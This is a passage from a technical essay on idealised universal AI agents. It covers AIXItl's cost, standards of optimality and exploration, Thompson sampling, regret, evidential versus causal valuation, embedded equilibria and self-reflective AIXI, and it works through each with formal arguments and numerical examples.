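Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them t steps of computation per action. Before it starts, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate the value they will achieve. Before each action, it runs these programs on the history so far. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its value, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could have its action chosen every time by outputting the maximum value. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof.

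Choosing each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × t operations. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, programs of 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary text. If each program may use a million operations, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second needs about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Doubling the computer's speed adds only one bit to l, so it would take about 67 million doublings to run programs large enough to fill the 8 megabytes of Russell and Subramanian's chess computer.

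AIXItl is also too slow to be one of the programs it searches over, since it takes about 2ˡ times as long as their time limit. On a machine fast enough to run AIXItl, a program outside that set might do much better, so we have no reason to call AIXItl bounded-optimal there. No computable rule can always determine how large l and t must be for AIXItl to come within 1/9 of AIXI's value, because on the reference machine with the safe and risky buttons, such a rule would solve the halting problem.

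### Convergence without an error rate

There is a good argument that an anytime algorithm is enough to make an ideal the limit of real agents. Suppose agent n spends n steps of computation on each action, then acts on its current guess of the ideal policy's action probabilities. At a discount factor of 0.9, only about the first 66 steps matter, and with two actions and four percepts there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ histories of that length. For each history of up to that length, some budget brings the guess as close as we like to the ideal's probabilities and keeps it there for all larger budgets. Because there are finitely many such histories, the largest of these budgets is enough for all of them. So as n grows, the value agent n achieves from the start approaches the ideal's in every environment, though nobody can say how large n has to be. If an ideal policy is not limit-computable, no single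 program run on larger and larger budgets can approach it in this way.

This argument assumes that patience and the set of percepts stay fixed. Suppose instead that agent n, which has a budget of n steps, has to bet on whether a program stops, and that the program counts to n + 1 and then stops. Agent n runs out of steps just before the end, bets that the program never stops, and loses. Every agent in the series loses this way, although the guesser is eventually right about each program and the ideal wins every bet. The program's description takes about 10 bits for a budget of a thousand steps and about 20 for a million, so the agents need either richer percepts or more patience to read it. As with the locked box, whether the agents approach the ideal depends on how fast the problems grow.

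The missing convergence rate also weakens the comparison with friction. If the coefficient of friction is 0.01, a block's acceleration falls short of the frictionless value by at most 0.01g, so an engineer knows how good the idealisation is. Limit-computability gives no such estimate. We could replace the first 10¹⁰⁰ guesses of an anytime algorithm with nonsense and it would still converge to the same limit. The property alone implies nothing about any buildable agent, and it doesn't guarantee that a faster agent is closer to the ideal than a slower one. Solomonoff's predictor does have a convergence rate in the amount of data. Leike and Hutter report that if a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most about E plus a term that grows like √E. But this bound assumes that the predictions are exact.

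If two strangers who reason about each other ran the same search for a reflective oracle, they would converge to the same one, and so could share an oracle without a common origin. Until the search settles, though, the faster agent may have abandoned a table that the slower one still uses. They could then crash, like the two drivers with different oracles, even though each acts well by its own table.

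Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embeddedness, largely because it is limit-computable. They concede that its main, serious limitation is that it is still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence, so it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement. For example, suppose an agent can give up 0.1 in value for a faster processor that affects only its own calculations and would raise its value from 0.5 to 0.8 before the 0.1 is subtracted. Reflective AIXI would refuse the processor because it already calculates perfectly and would gain nothing. A real agent that copied this choice would end up 0.2 worse off than if it had accepted.

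The first argument therefore establishes a limit for agents that differ only in how long they compute before each action, in worlds that do not change while they compute. For embedded agents, computation takes time and uses hardware that is part of the world, and the best action depends on how much computation they have left. A theory of embedded agents has to cover unfinished reasoning. Logical induction aims to do this with a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

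## Choose a sense of optimal that can be met

An agent with unlimited computing power can still do badly, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. A proposed ideal therefore needs a standard of performance for agents that start without this knowledge. The available standards range from one that every policy meets to one that no policy can meet.

### The two-door trap

An agent must choose one of two doors. In world L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to 0 forever. In world R, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p has a value of p in L and 1 − p in R. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Tossing a fair coin guarantees exactly 1/2.

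A Bayesian agent that gives L a weight of 0.9 goes left, and expects this to be worth 0.9. If the world is R, it gets a reward of 0 and becomes certain that it is in R, but it then gets 0 forever whatever it does. A faster computer wouldn't have helped, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence.

Leike and Hutter use a similar environment, in which the agent's first action leads to "heaven" or "hell". Both worlds are computable, so any class that includes all computable environments includes this trap.

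### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average performance across the class would be higher, but a Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest average.

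In the two-door worlds, however, every policy is Pareto optimal, because raising p helps in L and hurts in R. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true in the class of all computable environments:

1. Suppose a rival does at least as well as policy π everywhere and better somewhere. After some history, the two must choose different actions.
2. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't.
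3. This environment is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.
4. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

An agent that ignores its percepts and presses the same button forever is therefore Pareto optimal. Restricting the class to simpler environments doesn't help much, because the environment in the proof needs only finitely many states. Pareto optimality is still a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, as Hutter said, but every agent meets it.

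### Bayes-optimality

Bayes-optimality does exclude policies, and some policy always meets it under mild conditions, such as bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts. Its weakness is that it depends on the prior. A dogmatic prior, which predicts permanent punishment for any departure from a chosen policy, can make an agent follow almost any computable policy.

A Bayes-optimal agent can stay ignorant forever, even with a reasonable prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example without traps in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button gives 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it switching to 1 at step i.

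With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at step 0 is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45, or 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should experiment. But suppose it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will never pay is now 102/103, and a further try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455.$$

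The agent never tries the button again, so if the button starts giving reward at step 200, the agent keeps getting 1/2 when it could get 1.

According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has the same fault in some computable environments. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but doesn't always learn the value of actions it doesn't take. The fault disappears in some narrower classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In these environments, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs as well as one that knows the environment, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

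### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

An asymptotically optimal agent has to discover that the second button has started to pay. After a history h, its shortfall in the true environment μ is

$$\delta_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h)-V_{\mu^{\pi}}(h),$$

where V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that position. Theorists distinguish three standards, each of which the agent must meet in every environment in the class:

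- Strong asymptotic optimality requires δₜ to go to zero with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected value of δₜ to go to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality requires the average of δ₁ to δₜ to go to zero with probability one.

Suppose the second button never gives a reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, pressing it once lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.45. An agent that presses it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in its first million steps. Its average shortfall goes to zero, but the shortfall returns to 0.05 at every test, so the agent meets only the weak standard.

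Another agent starts a two-step test at step t with probability 1/t. Its expected shortfall goes to zero, so it also meets the standard in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, so with probability one the agent starts infinitely many tests, and halfway through each its shortfall is about 0.05. An agent that instead decides afresh at each step, pressing the second button with probability 1/t, meets even the strong standard here, because δₜ averages over coin tosses the agent has not yet made.

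All three standards measure the shortfall from the position the agent has reached. An agent behind the wrong door gets 0 forever, but any other agent there would too, so its shortfall is zero. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the two-door worlds.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. The two buttons show why this is true for an agent that never randomises. If the agent tests the second button infinitely often, it fails in the world where that button never pays. If it eventually stops testing, it fails in the world where the button starts to pay on the step after its last test.

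Leike and Hutter accordingly listed the strong standard as impossible in 2015. But an agent that randomises can avoid this impossibility, because it can keep testing with a probability that shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), also by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) read the 2011 theorem as a result about deterministic policies, which resolves its apparent conflict with the Inq result. Cohen, Catt and Hutter left open whether an agent with an unbounded horizon can also meet the strong standard.

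The chance of exploring can't follow a fixed schedule such as 1/t at step t. Suppose a button leads to lasting reward only if the agent presses it at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or a later power of two. The expected number of such presses over the agent's life is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the agent may well miss every opportunity. Inq instead explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so this probability goes to zero.

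The weak standard is easier to meet, but not trivial. Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that meets it under geometric discounting, where the discount factor is constant. They also proved that no computable deterministic policy meets it, and that even this standard is too strong for some discount functions. Leike later found a limit-computable agent that meets it.

### Thompson sampling

A simple change to a Bayesian agent makes it asymptotically optimal in mean. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between treatments or other options with unknown payoffs. In its general form, the agent repeats three steps:

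1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Act optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which future rewards carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight.
3. Update the weights on what happened, lower ε towards zero, and draw again.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent follows each draw for 44 steps. Following one draw for many steps matters because some rewards take many actions to reach. If an environment with a weight of 10% has a reward at the end of a 20-step corridor, the agent walks the whole corridor after about one draw in ten. If it drew again at every step, it would have to draw that environment 20 times in a row to reach the reward, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

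After a failed test at step 100, a Thompson sampler gives a total weight of 1/103 to worlds in which the second button starts to give reward later. The Bayes-optimal agent ignores this possibility forever, but the sampler will sooner or later draw one of these worlds and try the button again. If the button started to give reward at step 200, the first test after that reveals it. If the button never gives reward, each failure makes another test less likely. After a failure at step n, the worlds in which it starts later have a total weight of 1/(n + 3), so the expected shortfall goes to zero.

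Cohen and colleagues explain the general case in a similar way. The weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the sampler draws it infinitely often and learns what the optimal policy for that environment leads to. If another environment wrongly predicts a better result, the sampler eventually draws that one too, tests the prediction, and lowers the environment's weight. Leike proved with Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter that such a sampler is asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments.

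The sampler gives up some expected reward for this guarantee. In front of the two doors, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it goes left with probability 0.9. Its expected reward under its own prior is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 for the Bayes-optimal choice. In world R it still falls into the trap nine times out of ten.

### Players who do not know their game

Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for games in which the players know neither the rules nor each other's policies. When the players share a reflective oracle, each player's class of environments includes ones with other players who use Thompson sampling over that same class. The players must be able to estimate the prior weights with the oracle, and the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise a draw may fail to return any environment.

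Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. Some limit-computable policies achieve this in every computable game. The players need not know at the start that the others exist.

This leads the two matching pennies players, who were afraid to change their patterns, to try a change, because each eventually samples the world in which a change is safe.

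Exploration can lower a player's payoff in other games too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of Kalai and Lehrer, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The player gives this policy a weight of 99% and unconditional cooperation 1%. As long as both players cooperate, the two hypotheses predict the same moves, so the weights don't change.

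A Bayes-optimal player expects a total of 30 from cooperating and 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 14 = 14.36 from defecting, so it cooperates forever. A Thompson sampler eventually draws the hypothesis that its opponent always cooperates, and defects. Its opponent responds by defecting forever. Both are now playing best responses, as the theorem guarantees, but each permanently earns 1 per round instead of 3.

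### Regret

Regret counts such losses. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment, followed from the first step, minus the agent's own expected total:

$$R_n=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big].$$

The usual aim is sublinear regret, which means Rₙ/n goes to zero. An agent that goes left with probability p has regret (1 − p)n in world L and pn in world R. One of these is at least n/2, so no policy has sublinear regret in both worlds, and therefore none does in every computable environment.

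Agents can meet this standard, and theorists can say how quickly, when there are no traps. Leike reports a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic Markov decision processes. Up to constants and logarithms, regret after t steps is at most dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. With d = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, this comes to 0.4 per step after a million steps and 0.004 after ten billion. Leike also proves that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, where an agent can always make up for its mistakes.

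Unlike asymptotic optimality, a regret bound can constrain an agent's performance at a finite age. But an embedded agent can't assume that its world is recoverable, since one mistake may destroy its hardware.

### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality leads agents into traps, even though its appeal over regret is that an agent can still satisfy it after falling into one. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, the maximum. They prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible.

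An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which some computable plan of fixed length would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that this would be a great loss of capacity for an advanced agent, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

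The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything:

1. Take any finite plan and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan n times in that situation and never again.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has carried out the plan n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever.
3. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it also never makes the last attempt in the second one. There it keeps passing up a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 by some margin.
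4. It is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must carry out every such plan infinitely often.
5. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004. It can't survive infinitely many.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible in situations that make up a steady share of the agent's life. The same conclusion holds for Inq and Thompson sampling even if the environment contains a heaven.

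The robot at the nuclear site would have to keep going back into the irradiated rooms, because in some computable world the next visit brings perfect reward forever. AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he realised he might be missing a great deal.

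The recklessness comes from requiring an agent to succeed eventually in every environment in its hypothesis class, however improbable. A large class doesn't by itself force an agent to be reckless, as AIXI shows. A smaller class that ruled out hidden heavens would remove the need to look for them, but an agent needs a large class if its hypotheses are to include itself and its peers.

### A universal agent without a model of its world

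Kim and Lee show that an agent can come close to the strong standard without predicting its environment. Their agent, AIQI, is model-free, meaning it has no model of which percepts will follow its actions. For each possible action, it predicts only its return, the discounted reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

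For any ε above zero, Kim and Lee find settings with which AIQI's shortfall eventually stays at or below ε, with probability one. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough for AIQI to explore on one step in 1,000, round returns down to the nearest thousandth, and predict 66 steps ahead. It learns each return only after those 66 steps have passed, so it rotates among 104 predictors, which gives the returns time to arrive. The proof has three main steps:

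1. AIQI's predictions of its own returns converge to the truth, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Because it sometimes acts at random, the predictions become accurate for actions it doesn't prefer as well.
2. AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted return, so changing any single action would eventually gain very little.
3. If no single change would gain much at any of the next L steps, no complete change of plan would gain much either. Its gain is at most the discounted sum of the single-step gains, plus γᴸ for everything that comes later.

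The main assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that for every environment in the class, AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its returns. These probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, and therefore on its predictions. A reflective oracle meets this requirement if AIQI can break ties at random and use the oracle to estimate the environment's probabilities. The theorem assumes geometric discounting, but Kim and Lee extend it to discount functions that fall faster.

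They also prove that several AIQI agents that satisfy these assumptions converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. The same method works for Self-AIXI once it explores at random, and removes the need for Catt and colleagues' assumption about its behaviour off its usual path. But if AIQI learns from another policy's history, it may learn that policy's returns instead of its own, and fail where AIXI would succeed.

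An agent's value can be close to optimal even when the agent is very likely to be destroyed eventually. Suppose one button pays 0.8 forever and another destroys the agent, and AIQI has the settings above. Half of its random actions are fatal, so it has a 0.05% chance of destruction at every step. This lowers its value by only about 0.004, because rewards beyond the next few dozen steps hardly count. AIQI easily meets the standard of ε = 0.1 for as long as it lives, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is less than 1%.

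### When the agent itself can be destroyed

In a dualistic model, a destroyed agent keeps choosing actions and receiving zero reward, so we can still compare its policy's value with the best available. When an embedded agent is destroyed, nothing carries out its policy any more, so there is no later behaviour to call optimal. The agent's own exploration will probably destroy it before it reaches the future that asymptotic optimality describes.

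What counts as destruction is also unclear. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what happens. They point out that an agent might first arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and would then survive on some theories of personal identity. An embedded agent deciding which risks to take needs to settle this question, although a dualistic agent doesn't.

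Bayes-optimality is a better standard for an agent that can be destroyed. It applies from the first step, and it lets the agent weigh the chance of destruction against what an experiment might reveal. Suppose the robot's present value is 0.8, and an experiment has a 1% chance of raising it to 1 and a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The experiment isn't worth running, because the possible loss (0.8) is four times the possible gain (0.2). The agent can decline and still be Bayes-optimal. But the two probabilities come from its prior, and an agent with a different prior may be just as right to go ahead.

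Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from having the mentor choose an action, the more likely it is to ask. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of asking goes to zero, if its horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's policy. In their simulation of a small environment with traps, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. A mortal agent can meet this standard, but the standard is relative to the mentor, and a reckless mentor can still destroy Mentee. Mentee also may never discover what its mentor is too timid to try.

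## Choose how the agent values its own actions

A Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it needs an expected reward even for the actions it rejects. AIXI can calculate these from its hypotheses, which are environments that respond to any action. If an agent's hypotheses are instead universes, they give probabilities for its own actions as well as its percepts, and in some of them the agent would never take the action it is evaluating. The agent therefore needs a rule for what that action would have led to, and two reasonable rules lead to different ideal agents.

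### Evidential and causal valuation

An agent that values an action evidentially treats it as something it has observed. It gives more weight to the universes in which it was likely to take the action, and then predicts the next percept. An agent that values an action causally treats it as an intervention from outside, which tells it nothing about which universe it is in. After history h, the two predict that action a will produce percept e with probabilities

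$$\text{evidential: }\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a),\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_{\lambda} v(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

Here λ ranges over universes. The weights w depend on all percepts and actions, including a, while the weights v depend only on percepts. An evidential agent picks the action that would be the best news, and a causal agent picks the one with the best effects.

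The twin prisoner's dilemma separates them. An agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let p be the probability that the twin acts as the agent does, whichever action that is. An evidential agent expects

$$\text{cooperate: } 3p,\qquad \text{defect: } p+5(1-p)=5-4p,$$

so it cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

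A causal agent assigns probability q to its twin cooperating, and its own choice doesn't change q. It expects a payoff of 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better for every q, so the agent defects even if it is certain that its twin will do the same.

Causal theorists argue that the agent can't control the twin's move, and that defecting yields more whatever the twin does. Evidential theorists point out that twins who reason causally get 1 each, while twins who reason evidentially get 3 each.

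Other cases favour the causal agent. Suppose a robot may have a sensor fault that lowers its utility by 0.5, and robots with the fault tend to run a diagnostic. The chance of a fault is 0.6 for robots that run it and 0.2 for robots that don't. The diagnostic can't remove the fault, but it is worth 0.1 for other reasons. An evidential robot values running it at 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and skipping it at −0.1, so it skips a useful check to avoid bad news. A common reply is that the robot can notice its inclination to run the diagnostic, after which running it adds no evidence about the fault. But the same reply weakens the case for cooperating with a twin, because an agent that already knows its inclination learns little about its twin by acting on it.

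The two rules differ only if the agent's beliefs connect its own policy with the rest of the world. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 to both twins being cooperators, 0.4 to both being defectors, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. The chance that they act alike is 0.8, so an evidential agent cooperates. If it instead gives 0.25 to each case, the chance is 0.5, and it defects just as a causal agent would. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. To measure the connection within a universe, they divide the universe's weight by the product of the separate weights of its policy and environment, then take the logarithm. In the first example, the connection for two cooperators is log₂(0.4/(0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.68 bits.

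They choose evidential valuation for their own agents, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. It also suits current machine-learning models, which estimate the conditional probabilities it needs but don't easily represent interventions.

Evidential valuation brings back the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, where an agent certain to take the ten got 0/0 when it calculated the value of taking the five. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every finite history a positive probability. A universal prior does this automatically. The value is then always defined, but it can depend on very strange hypotheses. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.999 to a universe in which it takes the ten, and 0.001 to one in which it takes the five because somebody adds a $100 bonus to it. Conditional on taking the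 five, the second universe has probability 1, so the agent expects $105. Wyeth leaves open what happens to a self-predicting agent when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero.

### Planning one step or a whole sequence

An agent must also decide whether to choose its later actions now or predict them. A sequential planner assumes that it will control every later action and that each will be the best available. A one-step planner chooses only its present action and predicts the rest from its model of itself. With discount factor γ, the two values of action a are

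$$Q^{*}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(hae,a')\big],\qquad Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma V(hae)\big],$$

where V is the value the agent expects if it goes on to act as it predicts. A one-step planner still cares about the distant future, since V includes all later rewards.

For example, suppose a two-stage job is worth 1 if the agent does both stages properly and 0 otherwise, and a simpler job is worth 0.7. The agent predicts that it will fail at the second stage with probability 0.4. A sequential planner ignores this prediction and takes the two-stage job, while a one-step planner values that job at 0.6 and takes the simpler one.

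This choice is separate from the choice between causal and evidential valuation. For instance, Joint AIXI is evidential and plans a whole sequence, and Meulemans and colleagues study evidential agents of both kinds.

### Embedded equilibria

Evidential players don't treat the other players' policies as fixed, as players in a Nash equilibrium do, so Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for them. A subjective embedded equilibrium has two conditions:

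1. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs when it values its actions evidentially.
2. Each agent's beliefs give the right probabilities for what actually happens.

Twins who both cooperate can meet these conditions. Each believes that the other's action will match its own, so each expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate, as each predicted, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game.

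Their convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see every move. Suppose the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and each player plays an evidential best response. Then for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is an exact best response to its beliefs, but those beliefs may differ from the truth by up to ε.

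In one of their examples, two identical agents reach such an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns this a prior probability α, and otherwise treats the other's policy as drawn independently from a large class. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

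Suppose α is 1%, so both agents start by defecting. A copy is certain to match every move, while an independent opponent matches k defections in a row with some probability m, which falls as k grows. The odds in favour of a copy are therefore 1 to 99m, and the agents switch to cooperating when m falls below 1/99. Suppose 0.1% of the independent policies always defect against a defector, and half of the others still defecting stop in each round. Then m is about 0.017 after six rounds and 0.009 after seven, so both agents defect seven times and cooperate forever after. If 2% of the independent policies always defect, m never falls below 0.02 and both agents defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the prior determines which one the agents reach.

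Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take the possibility of copies seriously, but it doesn't show that real agents are copies. An evidential agent that overestimates how similar its opponents are to itself will cooperate with opponents who exploit it.

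Another weakness is that the second condition doesn't test beliefs about untried actions. When the agents must also learn their rewards, the conditions exclude almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. A dogmatic prior can supply such beliefs.

In this wider setting, a dualistic agent can also cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its move. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes its twin's. The embedded agent cooperates without this false belief, but its rewards and percepts don't distinguish it from the dualistic agent.

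For a less subjective standard, they define an embedded equilibrium, in which all players use the same rule to value actions that nobody takes. The rule is a distribution over universes that nature or a designer supplies. Suppose two players cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the distribution contains only universes in which the players act alike, defecting would yield a payoff of 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If the distribution holds the other player's policy fixed, defecting would yield 5, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a distribution of the second kind.

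Players who start with the same mixture over universes eventually behave almost as they would in an ε-embedded equilibrium, so the identical agents that learn to cooperate also meet this standard. But the distribution concerns only actions that have probability zero, so observation can't determine which distribution is right, and an ideal that relies on one leaves a free choice in its definition.

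### Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI

Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent of Catt and colleagues, plans one step ahead using two separate mixtures. One is over the policies it might be following, which it updates on its own actions, and the other is over environments, which it updates on percepts. Wyeth describes Self-AIXI as a model of policy distillation, in which a system learns to reproduce the results of planning so that it doesn't have to plan each time.

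Self-AIXI predicts itself, but its actions never change its beliefs about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues count it as dualistic. It can't treat its own choice as evidence about a twin, although it may cooperate if it believes in an environment that copies its moves. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI if two conditions hold. The first is that its policy belongs to the class it predicts with, as it does in the class that Wyeth and colleagues supplied. The second concerns actions that Self-AIXI doesn't take, and Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

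Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses one mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts. It values its present action evidentially and predicts its later ones:

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h,a\Big].$$

Here t is the present step, γᵢ is the weight of the reward at step i, and ξ is a universal mixture built with a reflective oracle. The oracle ensures that the mixture can predict the policy, which joint AIXI could not guarantee, so predictions converge along the agent's actual history. Using one mixture instead of two changes the prior by at most a constant factor. The one-step planning matters more for a theory of embeddedness. Wyeth chose it because it doesn't assume that the agent will control all its future actions.

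### The robot that learns it will misbehave

The cleaning robot example shows how self-prediction can change an agent's choice. As before, entering an irradiated room is worth 1 − 11q, where q is the chance that the robot misbehaves. AIXI would value every visit at 1, as though q were 0. If a self-reflective robot has misbehaved on three visits out of ten and expects to misbehave on the next with probability 0.3, it values entering at −2.3 and stays out.

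Wyeth represents the damage by a corruption function f, which takes the action the policy selects, and possibly the history, and returns the action the robot performs. If programs with access to the oracle can compute f, the policy and the environment, the true universe is in the hypothesis class, so the agent learns to predict its corrupted behaviour along the path it follows.

For the agent to value all its actions correctly, Wyeth needs the stronger assumption that f always has some fixed chance, however small, of producing each action. The agent's estimates then converge to the right values, and in the limit it selects an action within ε of the best. He acknowledges that under this assumption the agent explores without having to choose to. The corruption makes it try actions that a cautious Bayesian agent might refuse to try, with the same risk of destroying the agent as deliberate exploration.

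He also considers a case in which f acts in one of two simple ways, depending on the situation. In some situations, the selected action has no effect on what the agent does, so every selection is equally good. In the others, f has a fixed probability of replacing the selected action with a random one, small enough that the selected action remains the most likely. Self-reflective AIXI does as well as possible in both kinds of situation and, unlike AIXI, takes the corruption into account beforehand.

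It does less well if f swaps two actions. Suppose a technician has crossed the wires of a robot's left and right wheels, and turning right earns 1. The agent calculates that performing a right turn is best and selects "right", but the robot turns left and earns 0. The agent will learn to predict the left turn, but it will still select "right" the next time.

Hardened AIXI, an earlier agent by Wyeth and Hutter, handles this case. At each step it recalculates which actions it really performed and treats the swap as a feature of its environment, so it learns to select "left". Wyeth defends the newer agent, self-reflective AIXI, by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action we want to take if we have control. It does identify that action correctly, but an engineer who wants a robot that turns right needs the program that selects "left".

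### Sink or swim

Self-prediction can also keep an agent from carrying out a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Let staying put be worth 0.5, arriving 1, and drowning 0. A sequential planner values jumping at 1, because it will choose to swim. A one-step planner values jumping at the probability it assigns to swimming afterwards. If that probability is 0.4, it stays on the island. Its prediction is wrong, since once in the water it would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim, but it never jumps and so never learns this.

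The robot and the swimmer use the same rule but have different evidence. The robot has seen itself misbehave in the irradiated rooms, while the swimmer has never seen itself in the water. We could make the swimmer trust itself by having it plan the whole sequence of actions, but a robot built that way would go back into the radiation. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs between trusting one's own plans and reasoning about corruption.

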